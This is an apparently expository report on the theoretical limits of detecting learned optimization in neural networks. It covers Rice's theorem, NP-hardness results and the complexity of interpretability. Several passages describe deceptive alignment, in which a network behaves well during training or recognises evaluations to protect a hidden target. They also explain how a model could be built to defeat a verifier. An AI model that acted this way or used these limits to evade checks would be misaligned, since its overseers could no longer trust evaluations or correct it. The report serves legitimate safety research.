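# Undecidability and computational hardness of detecting optimization in neural networks

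## What detecting optimization in a network means

A neural network is a large arrangement of arithmetic operations whose behaviour depends on numbers called weights. Training, usually by gradient descent, adjusts the weights in small steps until the network scores well on an objective its developers chose. Nobody writes the resulting computation by hand, and in some networks it may include a search that compares possible outputs or plans by an internal criterion and returns the best one. AI safety researchers would like a method for determining whether a network contains such a search and what criterion it uses. Results from computability theory, complexity theory and cryptography limit what any such method can do, but researchers disagree about how much those limits matter for the networks people actually train.

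### Learned optimization and its target

The usual definitions come from Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through a space of possible outputs, policies or plans for those that score high on an objective function, and if the system explicitly represents that function. Learned optimization is the case where the optimizer is itself a trained network, and the criterion it searches to satisfy is its target. (Their own terms, common in the literature, are "mesa-optimization" and "mesa-objective".)

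The definition excludes things that were optimized but run no search themselves. A bottle cap is very good at keeping water in the bottle, but the person who designed it did the searching. Hubinger and colleagues put most image classifiers in the same group, because training has optimized them for low error but they don't optimize anything themselves.

Where a network does search, its target need not match the training objective, because training only selects for good scores on the training data. "Risks from Learned Optimization" gives the example of an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward throughout training, but they lead to different places in a maze with blue doors and other objects that are red. An agent that learned the second target may still navigate that maze perfectly, but it will go to a red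 object instead of a door.

Why would training produce a search at all? One reason is compression. A list of every turn through a long maze takes more space to write down than a general method for solving mazes, so a training process that favours short descriptions may arrive at the general method even if it only ever sees one maze. The other reason is variety, for which Hubinger and colleagues offer a small model. Measure optimization in bits, where one bit halves the set of candidates still in play. Training has P bits to spend on an environment with N different situations, each of which needs its own policy. A search that contributes x bits in every situation costs f(x) bits to build, and the remaining P − f(x) bits go into tuning, spread across all N situations. Each situation then gets

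(P − f(x))/N + x

bits in total. To pick round numbers, let P be 1,000 and let a 10-bit search cost 400. With 2 situations, tuning alone gives each of them 500 bits, and building the search cuts that to 310. With 1,000 situations, tuning alone gives each a single bit, while building the search gives 10.6. The balance tips at N = 40.

They rightly call this a toy model. It assumes that the effort needed to build a search does not depend on N, and it ignores whether gradient descent, which moves by small improvements, can reach a search that only helps once most of it is in place. Pressure for fast running times would also favour rules worked out in advance. Still, the argument is not limited to agents in mazes. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) extends it to any flexible model trained by gradient descent, including one that predicts the next word. The whole idea was speculative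 in 2019, but *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) has since claimed a real instance in a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban.

Developers might want to detect optimization because a network could contain a powerful search they never intended, and that search could have the wrong target. Testing the network's behaviour helps with both problems, up to a point. It is harder to detect what Hubinger and colleagues call deceptive alignment, in which a capable network behaves well during training because good behaviour protects a different target from correction. If such a network can recognise a test, the test reveals little. Paul Christiano returned in 2026 to lead the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of explaining neural networks. In *Returning to ARC*, he argues that AI systems are already fully aware when someone is evaluating them, and that a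 system that simply wanted wide deployment would look aligned in every evaluation. If he is right, evidence about a system's target has to come from inside the network.

### Two route-finders

A network could take a start and a destination from among a town's 50 junctions and return the shortest route between them. There are 50 × 49 = 2,450 possible journeys.

The first network, the Searcher, holds the length of every road in its weights. Its first layers list the junctions one road away from the start, with their distances. Each later block of layers extends the routes by one more road, adds up the lengths, and keeps the shortest candidate for each junction. After 49 rounds it has the answer, since no shortest route in a town of 50 junctions uses more than 49 roads. If training produced this network, this is learned optimization, with the set of routes as the space and low total length as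 the target.

The second network, the Table, stores 2,450 finished routes and reads out the one that matches the input without comparing any routes. Hubinger and colleagues treat this as the clear negative case, because a model that independently learns the correct output for each input is never an optimizer.

Suppose both networks break ties the same way, so that they return the same route for every journey. A behavioural property depends only on the input-output function, so the two networks share all such properties. For example, either both send some traveller over the old bridge or neither does. Whether a network searches is a structural property, which depends on how it computes the function, and the two networks differ in this respect. Editing the weights reveals the difference. Raising the stored length of one road in the Searcher reroutes every journey for which a detour is now shorter.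 The Table stores no road lengths, and editing one of its stored routes changes only one journey.

Structure matters in practice mostly because it helps predict behaviour that no one has observed yet. For this town, where the outputs agree on all 2,450 journeys, the difference in structure perhaps doesn't matter. But real networks take far more inputs than anyone can try, so the tester sees agreement on a sample and has to guess at the rest. A network that computes its outputs from a target will tend to keep producing outputs that serve that target in unfamiliar conditions, whereas a network that only stores answers has no basis for answering inputs it hasn't stored.

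The same example shows the difference between a target and an apparent target. An observer could describe both route-finders as minimizing distance. Hubinger and colleagues call this apparent target the behavioural objective, and point out that even a brick arguably has one, which is to behave like that brick. Only the Searcher has a target in the stricter sense, and its outputs would not show which target it has. If traffic in the town moves at one speed everywhere, a network that minimizes travel time returns the same routes as one that minimizes distance. Researchers also disagree about whether a network's target is always well defined, even when its weights are known.

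### Detection as a decision problem

A detector is a procedure that takes a network M and returns a verdict. A precise statement of the task must specify what the detector receives, what it must answer, and for which networks the answer must be correct.

A detector with black-box access can only run M on inputs of its choice. The route-finders show that this is not enough to answer a structural question. The Table and the Searcher give the same reply to every query, so a deterministic detector reaches the same verdict on both and is wrong about one of them. Randomizing does not help. If the detector outputs "search" with probability p on both networks, it errs with probability p on the Table and 1 − p on the Searcher, and at least one of these is a half or more. This holds however much computing time the detector has. A detector with white-box access receives all the weights, which differ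 between the two networks, so it can in principle tell them apart, but it still has to analyze the weights to do so.

Detection may require only a yes-or-no answer to "does M perform learned optimization?", or it may require naming the target. The second requirement is stronger, though one can break it into yes-or-no questions such as "is the target route length?". Hubinger and colleagues wanted both kinds of answer, but conceded that there was no general and precise definition of "optimizer" to check a network against. For example, it is unclear whether a third route-finder would count if it stored the routes between ten main junctions and searched only for the stretches at either end. A theorem needs an exactly defined property, so the proofs in this field concern such properties, and extending them to learned optimization requires a separate argument. Rice's theorem, the best-known undecidability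 result about programs, covers only behavioural properties.

A definition of detection must also specify which networks the detector has to be right about. A worst-case detector must be right about every network in a class, including networks built by hand to defeat it. A weaker detector must be right about most networks, but "most" is undefined until we specify how the networks are sampled, and networks with random weights look very little like trained ones. A third kind must be right about the networks that a given training process produces. Whether a method works can depend on which standard we use. Suppose the route-finder also takes a list of closed roads, in a town with 100 roads. There are 2¹⁰⁰ patterns of closure, about 10³⁰, and no computer can hold a table of that size. A tester who knows that the network has a few million weights and handles closures correctly can rule out the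 plain table without opening the network, but can't rule out some compact set of rules that involves no search. If training never produced such rules, the black-box test would be good evidence of search.

### Computability and complexity in brief

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computability and Complexity* (2004) calls a problem *decidable*, or computable, if a computing device can solve it in principle. For any finite town, whether a route-finder ever uses the old bridge is decidable, because a computer can run every journey and check. Gödel, Turing and Church showed in the 1930s that some problems are *undecidable*. The standard example is the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program, run on a given input, ever stops. No single procedure answers this correctly for all programs. Only an infinite family of questions can be undecidable, because for any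 one program and input, either "print yes" or "print no" is a correct procedure, even if nobody knows which.

A decidable problem can still take too long to solve. Checking the bridge question for a single journey over 2¹⁰⁰ closure patterns, at a billion patterns a second, would take about 40 trillion years. Complexity theorists therefore study how the number of steps grows with the size n of the problem. An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if some fixed power of n bounds its steps, and theorists call such an algorithm efficient. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, contrasts multiplying two n-digit numbers, which takes about n² steps by the school method, with factoring an n-digit number, which takes roughly 2 raised to the cube root of n steps by the fastest known method. He admits that the convention gives odd results in extreme cases, since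 an algorithm that needs n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps counts as efficient and one that needs 1.00000001ⁿ does not. Such cases rarely come up in practice.

*NP* is the class of yes-or-no problems where every "yes" has a short proof that one can check in polynomial time, though finding the proof may be much harder. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Computational Complexity* gives the example of a jigsaw puzzle, which may take a painstaking search to assemble but only a glance to check once finished. The question "Is there a pattern of closures for which the network uses the bridge?" has this form, because anyone who has such a pattern can check it by running the network once.

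*coNP* is the counterpart of NP in which a "no" answer has a short proof. An example is the claim "The network never uses the bridge, whatever the closures." A single pattern of closures in which the network uses the bridge refutes the claim, but there may be no short proof that it is true. Most safety guarantees have this form, since they rule something out on every input.

A problem is *NP-hard* if a polynomial-time method for it would give a polynomial-time method for everything in NP. One example is circuit satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether any input makes a single-output circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates output 1. NP-hard problems have no polynomial-time algorithms if P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, is smaller than NP. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* lists this conjecture as open, but Aaronson reports that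 essentially all complexity theorists work on the assumption that it holds.

*Advice* is an extra string that points out structure in the circuit being examined. (Textbooks also use the word for a different idea, a string that depends only on the length of the input.) *A computational no-coincidence principle*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), gives the example of a circuit with 3n input bits and 3n output bits, where the question is whether any input ending in n zeros produces an output that also ends in n zeros. Trying every such input takes 2²ⁿ runs. If the advice is "every wire passes through exactly one NOT gate", a verifier can confirm this gate by gate and conclude that n zeros always come out as n ones. Advice in ARC's sense need not amount to a proof, because the verifier may accept some circuits that lack the property, as long as this rarely happens with random circuits.

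The last distinction, between *worst case* and *average case*, applies to everything above. NP-hardness describes the worst case and leaves open how hard the typical instance is. Jigsaws, for example, are hard in general, and a large one with no picture may be infeasible, but most jigsaws in shops come with a picture, which makes them easier.

### The rival views

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, conclude from the impossibility results that developers should build systems from operations already proven safe instead of inspecting arbitrary models after the fact. Others answer that trained networks are not the worst case. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) is pessimistic about general guarantees but grants that the theorems do not make every restricted system hard to verify. Christiano (2026), in *Explaining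 computational phenomena*, conjectures that every surprising behaviour of a computation has a good explanation, and argues that efficient methods might find it. Agarwal (2026), in *On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification*, proves that a verifier can have any two of the following properties but not all three: certifying only aligned systems, covering all inputs, and running in polynomial time. This suggests choosing which property to give up.

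## The argument from Rice's theorem

The broadest argument against a general detector of learned optimization rests on Rice's theorem. Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, proved that no procedure can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. The proof is short and undisputed, but whether the theorem rules out such a detector depends on how closely a trained network resembles an arbitrary program and on whether pursuing a target is a property of behaviour alone.

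### The theorem and its proof

A program computes a function whose value on each input is the program's output, or is undefined if the program runs forever. Programs with different code can compute the same function, as the Table and the Searcher do. A property of functions is non-trivial if at least one program computes a function with the property and at least one computes a function without it. In its modern form, Rice's theorem states that, for any non-trivial property, no program can take the code of an arbitrary program and always correctly report whether the function it computes has the property. Rice worked with sets of numbers that a program can list, and concluded that no general method can extract any information about such a set from the program that lists it.

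To apply this to targets, let G be a target such as low total route length, and take "pursues G" in a purely behavioural sense: for every input, the program returns an output that scores best on G. Let O be a program that does this. The Searcher will serve. Now suppose someone has a detector D that takes any program and correctly returns whether it pursues G. D would then solve the halting problem:

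1. Take any program M and any input w, where we want to know whether M stops on w.
2. Write a new program T. On any input x, T first runs M on w and ignores the result, then runs O on x and returns O's output.
3. Give the code of T to D.

If M stops on w, T gets past its opening stage on every input and returns exactly what O returns, so T pursues G and D returns "yes". If M runs forever, T never returns anything, so it does not pursue G and D returns "no". D's answer about T therefore shows whether M stops on w. Getting this answer requires writing T but not running it, and T is easy to write because it is little more than the code of M and O joined together. No procedure solves the halting problem for every M and w, so D cannot exist.

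The proof treats a program that never answers as one that does not pursue G. But such a program has some other properties, such as never returning a harmful output. To show that this property is undecidable too, we replace O with a program that does return harmful outputs. T is then harmless exactly when M runs forever, so a detector for harmlessness would again solve the halting problem.

### Inner alignment as a property of programs

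In a 2024 preprint, Melo and colleagues apply Rice's theorem to inner alignment, the question of whether a model implements an objective that people have already specified perfectly. The published version, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), keeps the same proof. They represent the objective as a judge function J, which takes an input i and an output o and returns "true" if o is acceptable for i. J must reject at least one pair and accept at least one output for every input. A model M is aligned if J(i, M(i)) is true for every i. Because J receives only inputs and outputs, two models that compute the same function are either both aligned or both misaligned, so Rice's theorem applies. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that they are restating established theorems in the language of AI.

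They also give a more direct argument. Suppose a verifier V exists. Build a model that contains V, runs V on the model's own code, and then does the opposite of the verdict. If V returns "aligned", the model produces an unacceptable output, and if V returns "misaligned", it produces only acceptable ones. V is wrong about this model whatever it returns. (A program can obtain its own code by a standard construction, so this step is legitimate.)

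The model defeats V only because it can run V, so it needs at least as much computing power as V. A verifier that uses more computation than the model has available is safe from this trick. Melo and colleagues reply that checking any finite computer would take a much larger one, which would itself need checking by a still larger one, so some machine always remains unchecked. That is true, but a developer who wants to inspect one network needs only one larger computer, and the checking program it runs could be simple enough for people to verify by hand.

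The same reasoning applies to checks made while a system is running. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* cites a 2021 proof by Alfonseca and colleagues that, for sufficiently expressive systems, no procedure can decide whether an action will cause harm.

Melo and colleagues motivate their proof with the possibility that a model has learned to optimize for the wrong target. But J depends only on a model's outputs, so a model that searches for the wrong target counts as aligned if it returns acceptable outputs on every input. If the Searcher counts as aligned, the Table does too. The theorem therefore leaves open whether a general procedure could detect the search.

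### Whether a program ever searches

Whether a program searches is a structural property, so Rice's theorem doesn't cover it. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, calls structural properties decidable. His example is whether a machine's description has at most 100 states, which can be checked by counting. But other structural properties are undecidable, such as whether a network ever reaches a certain internal state. Melo and colleagues list this among the properties that Rice's theorem covers. Strictly speaking, it doesn't belong there, because two programs with identical outputs can pass through different states, so its undecidability needs a separate proof.

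For search, suppose a program contains a clearly marked search routine, and we want to know whether any input makes the program execute it. Given M and w as before, we write a program U whose input is a journey through the town and a whole number n. U simulates M on w for n steps. If M has stopped by then, U runs the Searcher; otherwise, it looks up the route in the Table. U returns the same shortest route either way.

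U always finishes, and its outputs don't depend on M or w, so we know its input-output behaviour completely. Yet some input makes U run its search if and only if M stops on w, because a large enough n will reach the step where M stops. A detector for "ever executes its search routine" would therefore solve the halting problem. A general procedure can fail here even when it has the full code and a complete description of the program's input-output behaviour.

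This proof relies on the search routine being marked. U simulates M by stepping through its instructions, and M might itself compare candidates and keep the best one. Under a looser definition of search, U might then count as searching even when it never reaches the marked routine, and the proof would fail. The proof therefore doesn't yet cover learned optimization, which has no definition precise enough to settle such cases. The proof also depends on asking whether U ever executes its search. Checking whether it does so on one particular input takes a single run, and checking whether the routine appears in the code only requires reading it.

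### Finite networks

An ordinary feedforward network cannot implement a program like T. It performs the same fixed number of operations on every input, so it cannot run an arbitrary M for as long as M takes. If its input has L bits, there are 2ᴸ possible inputs, and Melo and colleagues point out that a computer could run the network on all of them and apply J to each output. Every property of the network's outputs is therefore decidable. So is any exactly defined question about what happens inside the network, because the computer can record every intermediate value. For most real networks, checking every input would take impractically long, a limitation that belongs to complexity theory.

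Melo and colleagues also claim that guaranteeing that a system halts makes its other non-trivial properties decidable. This is true when the number of possible inputs is finite, but not in general. For example, a program can take a number n, run M on w for n steps, and return "harmful" if M has stopped and "harmless" if it hasn't. This program halts on every input, but it returns "harmful" for some n exactly when M stops on w. Rice proved more generally in 1953 that, even for programs that always halt, no procedure can decide a non-trivial property of the whole set of outputs. The problem remains undecidable for primitive recursive functions, which programs can compute using only loops with a limit fixed before they begin. These results do not apply to a feedforward network, because it has a limited number of possible inputs as well as a limited running time.

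Gumbau Mezquita objects to the appeal to finiteness on different grounds. He uses a theorem about first-order logic, whose sentences describe a structure by stating what holds for all or some of its elements. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no procedure can decide, for every such sentence, whether it is true in all finite structures.

The proof again uses the halting problem. For any machine M, we can write a sentence that describes a completed run of M. Its clauses define a grid of moments and memory cells, fix the memory's starting contents, require each moment to follow from the previous one by M's rules, and require M to reach its halting state at some moment. If M halts after 1,000 steps, a grid large enough to hold those steps makes the sentence true, but if M never halts, no finite grid does. A computer that tries larger and larger structures will eventually find one that works,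 if one exists. Otherwise, it will search forever without confirming that there is none.

Gumbau Mezquita concludes that certifying one fixed finite system is decidable by exhaustive search, but that certifying a property across all possible finite hardware configurations is not. In his view, restricting AI to finite machines that always halt shifts the difficulty without removing it.

His conclusion is correct, but it doesn't address the case of a developer checking a finished network, which is a single finite structure. Trakhtenbrot's theorem is relevant to someone who wants one certificate that covers systems of every size. Gumbau Mezquita thinks AGI would need such a certificate because a system that rewrites itself could become any of those systems. Even then, the theorem only rules out a procedure that works for every specification, and a particular specification may have an easy proof.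 For example, if the last step of a network clips its output to between 0 and 1, the output stays in that range however large the network is.

### Systems closer to unbounded computation

The standard model of unbounded computation is the Turing machine, a device that follows fixed rules and can use as much memory as it needs. A system that can simulate every Turing machine is called Turing complete, and Rice's theorem applies fully to such systems. Several neural architectures are Turing complete in theory, but each requires some resource to grow without limit.

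*A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) dates the proof for recurrent networks to 1996. These networks carry a set of numbers, called a hidden state, from one step to the next. According to *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026), the construction stores the machine's entire memory in the digits of the hidden state, so the precision has to grow in proportion to the memory in use. In practice, hidden states have fixed precision. One that holds 1,000 numbers at 16 bits each has at most 2¹⁶⁰⁰⁰ possible values. Without new input, the hidden state must eventually repeat an earlier value, and the network then repeats the same sequence of states, so it is decidable in principle whether the network ever reaches a given state.

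Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, have a fixed number of layers, which limits what they can compute in a single pass. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that essentially all known results tend to place transformers without intermediate text inside TC⁰, the class of problems solvable by reasonably small circuits of constant depth with gates that take majority votes. If a transformer can write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, and read them back, the text can serve as a Turing machine's memory. With no limit on the text's length, a transformer can simulate any Turing machine, and in one such construction the numerical precision grows only logarithmically.

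*Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025) removes the need for growing precision. The model keeps a fixed number of bits, and only its context window, the text it can read at once, gets longer. With a window of length s(n), where n is the length of the input, the model can solve exactly the problems that a Turing machine can solve with about s(n) cells of memory. A single fixed transformer of this kind can compute any computable function if the prompt contains the right program. The infinite family that undecidability requires can therefore consist of one network with different prompts, and no procedure can tell, for every prompt, whether that network will ever write a particular word.

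Turing completeness results for the transformer alone depend heavily on the idealizing assumptions. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026) finds that, in its setting, which allows inputs of unlimited length, rounding errors prevent finite-precision transformers from reproducing some Turing machines, including one for arithmetic. It also finds that agents are Turing complete even at finite precision if they combine transformers with modules for decision-making, execution and memory.

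Agents are probably the most relevant case in practice. A language model usually stops when it produces an end-of-text marker, but it is not guaranteed to produce one, so the surrounding software ensures that it stops by imposing a maximum length. Melo and colleagues observe that stopping is no longer guaranteed when another program calls the model in a loop, unless the loop has its own limit. Some methods for improving reasoning add the word "Wait" when a model would otherwise stop, so that it keeps going.

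Still, deployed agents have finite storage, and strictly speaking every question about an agent with fixed storage and a fixed environment is decidable. Melo and colleagues answer that decidability means little for a machine with 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible states, which is what a single megabit of memory allows. They would want a system that checkers could examine exhaustively in something like 2⁸⁰ steps. This is a sensible engineering standard, but it concerns how much computation checking takes, whereas Rice's theorem concerns what remains impossible even with unlimited computation.

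### One procedure for all programs

Even for an idealized agent with unlimited memory, Rice's theorem rules out only a single procedure that is right about every program. Rice himself wrote: "Of course there will exist special methods for particular functions." *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) gives the same warning. The mistake appears in a forum thread, *Rice’s Theorem says that AIs can’t determine much from studying AI source*, whose opening post argues that one AI could not reliably work out another's decision theory by reading its code. One reply points out that a program consisting only of "return 0" obviously halts. Another objects that the same reasoning would prevent anyone from establishing anything about any program.

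A detector can also avoid the theorem by sometimes returning "don't know", while always finishing and being right whenever it returns yes or no. A detector that always returns "don't know" meets these conditions. A more useful example, from the forum thread, is the programming language Coq, whose type checker accepts only programs that halt. It achieves this by also rejecting some programs that would have halted.

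Rice's theorem implies that any such detector returns "don't know" for infinitely many programs. If there were only finitely many, adding a list of their correct answers would make the detector complete. But the theorem does not show how often a detector would return "don't know" in practice, or whether it would do so for any program that training would produce.

The self-referential model from Melo and colleagues can be adapted to give an explicit example of one of these difficult programs. The program runs the detector on the program's own code. If the detector returns "pursues G", the program does nothing, and if it returns anything else, the program runs O. A detector that is never wrong has to return "don't know" here, because either definite answer would be false. Anyone who knows that the detector is never wrong can therefore work out that the program will run O and pursue G. So even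 a program built to defeat a particular detector can be easy for someone else to understand.

There are also limits on what can be proved about individual programs, but they depend on the choice of axioms. Suppose some reliable set of axioms could prove or refute "this program pursues G" for every program. A computer could then decide the question for any program by listing all the proofs until it reached the relevant one, but Rice's theorem rules out such a complete detector. Every reliable set of axioms therefore leaves some programs unsettled. Gumbau Mezquita similarly concludes from Gödel's incompleteness theorem that some systems are safe even though a given formal framework cannot prove it. The question can always be settled for a feedforward network, because a record of its output on every possible input is a proof, though usually one far too long to write down.

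## The argument from computational complexity

Trying every input settles any exactly defined question about a feedforward network, but it takes far too long even for small networks. A network with 300 binary inputs has 2³⁰⁰ possible inputs, about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. If P differs from NP, no polynomial-time method can replace this enumeration for every network. The proof uses networks in which determining whether a search is ever active amounts to solving a standard NP-hard problem.

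### A search behind a formula

The standard problem is 3-SAT, which asks whether some assignment of true and false to a list of variables satisfies a formula. The formula consists of clauses, all of which must hold. Each clause joins three literals with "or", where a literal is a variable or its negation. 3-SAT is NP-complete, meaning that it belongs to NP and is also NP-hard. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) shows how to turn such formulas into networks, using this example (∨ means "or", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not"):

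(x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ x₃) ∧ (¬x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ ¬x₃) ∧ (¬x₂ ∨ x₃ ∨ x₄)

Write 1 for true and 0 for false, so that ¬x has the value 1 − x. The network uses ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Each clause gets one unit, which computes ReLU(1 − the sum of the clause's literals). If all three literals are 0, the unit outputs 1. If any of them is 1, the sum is at least 1 and the unit outputs 0. The unit therefore outputs 1 exactly when its clause fails. For the example, the units are

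c₁ = ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃)

c₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 1)

c₃ = ReLU(x₂ − x₃ − x₄)

and a final unit, g = ReLU(1 − c₁ − c₂ − c₃), outputs 1 if no clause fails and 0 otherwise. On the input 1, 0, 1, 0 the second clause fails, so c₂ = 1 and g = 0. On the input 1, 0, 0, 0 every clause holds and g = 1.

Now let g control a route-finder. Besides the journey, this route-finder takes n switches x₁, …, xₙ that have nothing to do with the roads. It contains the Table, which returns the shortest route, and a module that searches for the fastest route. Code each route as a list of zeros and ones, with one entry per road. If T and S are the Table's and the module's values for a given road, the network returns

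ReLU(T − g) + ReLU(S − (1 − g)).

The network returns T when g = 0, because the second term vanishes, and S when g = 1, because the first term vanishes. As long as the fastest and shortest routes differ for at least one journey, the search module changes the output on some input if and only if some setting of the switches satisfies the formula.

This is easy to check for the example, since 10 of the 16 settings satisfy the formula. But the construction works for any formula, and it adds only one unit per clause and a few more for the gate. A polynomial-time detector for "does this module ever affect the output?" would therefore decide 3-SAT in polynomial time. This makes the question NP-hard, even for a detector that has all the weights and knows exactly which units make up the module. The detector has to determine whether any setting satisfies the formula, while the network only checks the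 one setting it receives.

Certifying that the module never affects the output is coNP-hard because it means certifying that no setting satisfies the formula. ARC's question about inputs and outputs that end in n zeros is coNP-hard in the same way. Agarwal's result that a verifier must give up one of three properties reflects the same difficulty.

The argument also covers a structural property. If the Searcher replaces the module, the outputs never depend on g, because the Searcher returns the same routes as the Table. Deciding whether any returned route comes from the Searcher is still as hard as before. Like the program U in the undecidability argument, this version relies on a marked search routine. A developer who could recognise a search module might reject every network that contains one, active or not. The reduction doesn't show how hard it is to recognise one.

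### Small networks are not easy in general

The construction assumes that every switch is 0 or 1. If a network also accepts values in between, setting every switch to ½ makes the literals in each clause sum to 1.5, so no clause fails and g = 1 whatever the formula. Proofs for real-valued inputs need an extra part that rules this out. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* requires ReLU(r − ½) + ReLU(½ − r) − ½ to equal 0 for every switch value r, which happens only when r is 0 or 1.

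These hardness results hold even for very simple networks. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) proves hardness for a single hidden layer of 2n + m ReLU units, where n is the number of variables and m the number of clauses. An informal blog proof, *Finding backdoors mechanistically is NP-hard*, also uses one hidden layer and presents the result as a limit on detecting backdoors, which it treats as inputs that push some output past a threshold. Deciding whether two ReLU networks compute the same function is coNP-complete, according to *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024).

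*Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) restricts the width instead of the depth. It proves that verification is NP-complete for networks with only four units per layer and a single real number between 0 and 1 as input. The construction encodes a truth assignment as that number in base 4, with the digit 1 for true and 3 for false. For example, "true, false, true" becomes 0.131 in base 4, which is 29/64. The layers extract one digit at a time and keep a record of the clauses.

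The choice of digits matters because a ReLU network computes a continuous function, so its output cannot jump between neighbouring inputs. The gap between numbers that start with 1 and those that start with 3 gives the function room to change. Another part of the network outputs zero only near valid codes. Verification takes polynomial time with one unit per layer. The cases of two and three units remain open for arbitrary inputs between 0 and 1. Bournez and colleagues also prove that approximating the network's lowest output to within a certain constant is NP-hard at width four.

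This theorem rules out narrowness as a general remedy, but it depends on inputs of unlimited precision. Each variable takes two bits of the input, so a formula with 300 variables needs a 600-bit number. A network that receives a single 16-bit number has only 65,536 possible inputs, and a computer can try them all in a moment.

### Explaining a single decision

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) examines how hard it is to explain what a model did, which one might hope is easier than guaranteeing what it will never do. The paper considers the same questions for three classes of model. Suppose a model takes a list of closed roads and answers whether a certain journey crosses the old bridge. One question is how few roads would have to open or close to change the answer for a given list. Another is which roads form a sufficient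 reason, meaning a set whose state determines the answer whatever the state of the others. A third is how many ways of completing the list lead to "yes" when the state of some roads is fixed.

The simplest models in the comparison are perceptrons, which compare one weighted sum of the inputs with a threshold. Decision diagrams, which include decision trees, test one input at a time and branch on its value. The third class is ordinary ReLU networks with hidden layers.

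| Query | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | ReLU networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k inputs change the answer? | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Do these particular inputs settle the answer? | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Do some k inputs settle the answer? | NP-complete | polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| How many completions give "yes"? | polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

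The class Σ₂ᵖ contains questions of the form "is there a choice such that, whatever else happens, the result holds?" Theorists believe it is larger than NP, because even checking a proposed choice can be coNP-hard. The class #P contains problems that count solutions, such as the satisfying assignments of a formula. In the gated route-finder, such a count gives the proportion of switch settings that turn on the search. Barceló and colleagues show that an efficient algorithm can approximate the count for perceptrons, but that no efficient algorithm can do so for ReLU networks under standard assumptions.

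The problem in the first row of the table is whether changing at most k inputs can change a network's answer. For a perceptron, one can rank the inputs by how strongly each supports the current answer, change the top k, and see whether the answer changes. But a network with hidden layers can encode vertex cover, an NP-complete problem. Suppose each input represents a camera at one junction in a town, and the network answers "yes" if every road has a camera at one or both ends. Starting with no cameras, changing at most k inputs can produce a "yes" exactly when k cameras are enough to cover every road.

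These results mostly support the common view that simpler models are easier to explain, but the ranking depends on the query. Finding a small sufficient reason is NP-complete even for a decision tree, which is often considered the model of transparency. In theory, depth also matters. Under an unproven assumption about certain complexity classes, the minimum-change query is strictly harder with 36 layers than with 6 for networks whose weights have few digits. Barceló and colleagues do not claim that their measure captures what people mean by "interpretable", and they suggest looking beyond the worst case for parameters that track difficulty in practice.

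### Finding the part responsible

A person looking for learned optimization needs to know about the network's internals, such as which neurons do the searching. Interpretability researchers call a set of neurons that produces some behaviour a circuit, but this report uses "subnetwork" to avoid confusion with circuits of logic gates. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) determines how hard it is to find various kinds of subnetwork in ReLU networks.

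The basic query is to find a *sufficient* subnetwork, meaning at most u neurons that reproduce the network's output with all the others removed. The local version requires this only for given inputs, and the global version requires it for every possible input. Other queries involve intervening on the full network. In *ablation*, the goal is to find a few neurons whose removal changes the output, and *clamping* fixes their values instead of removing them. The goal of *patching* is to produce another input's output by copying in the values that some neurons had on that input. A *necessary* set shares at least one neuron with every sufficient subnetwork. The *robustness* query is whether the output stays the same no matter which k neurons are removed from a given group.

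| Query | Given inputs | All inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient subnetwork of limited size | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Ablation, clamping or patching | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Necessary set | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Robustness to removal | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
| Number of sufficient subnetworks | #P-complete | #P-hard |
| Quasi-minimal sufficient subnetwork | polynomial | open |
| Neurons that respond to a concept | polynomial | open |

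Some NP-hard problems become manageable when one feature of the problem stays small. Vertex cover with k cameras, for example, takes about 2ᵏ steps multiplied by the size of the town, so placing ten cameras is feasible even in a large city. Adolfi and colleagues looked for features that would help in the same way with interpreting networks, and mostly found none. Under a standard assumption, no algorithm of this kind finds sufficient subnetworks, even if the network's depth, the number of its inputs and outputs, the size of its weights and the size of the requested subnetwork all stay small. Shallow networks are therefore no easier to interpret in this sense. Robustness is an exception, because if only 20 neurons are candidates for removal, a computer can try all of the roughly one million ways to remove some of them.

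Approximation doesn't help much either. If the goal is the smallest sufficient subnetwork, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a result within a fixed number of neurons of it, or one arbitrarily close to it in proportion to its size. Methods that use randomness or make a small number of errors fail too. However, the result about errors only excludes methods whose number of errors grows polynomially with the size of the problem. The number of possible networks grows exponentially, so a method that is wrong about one network in a million could still exist.

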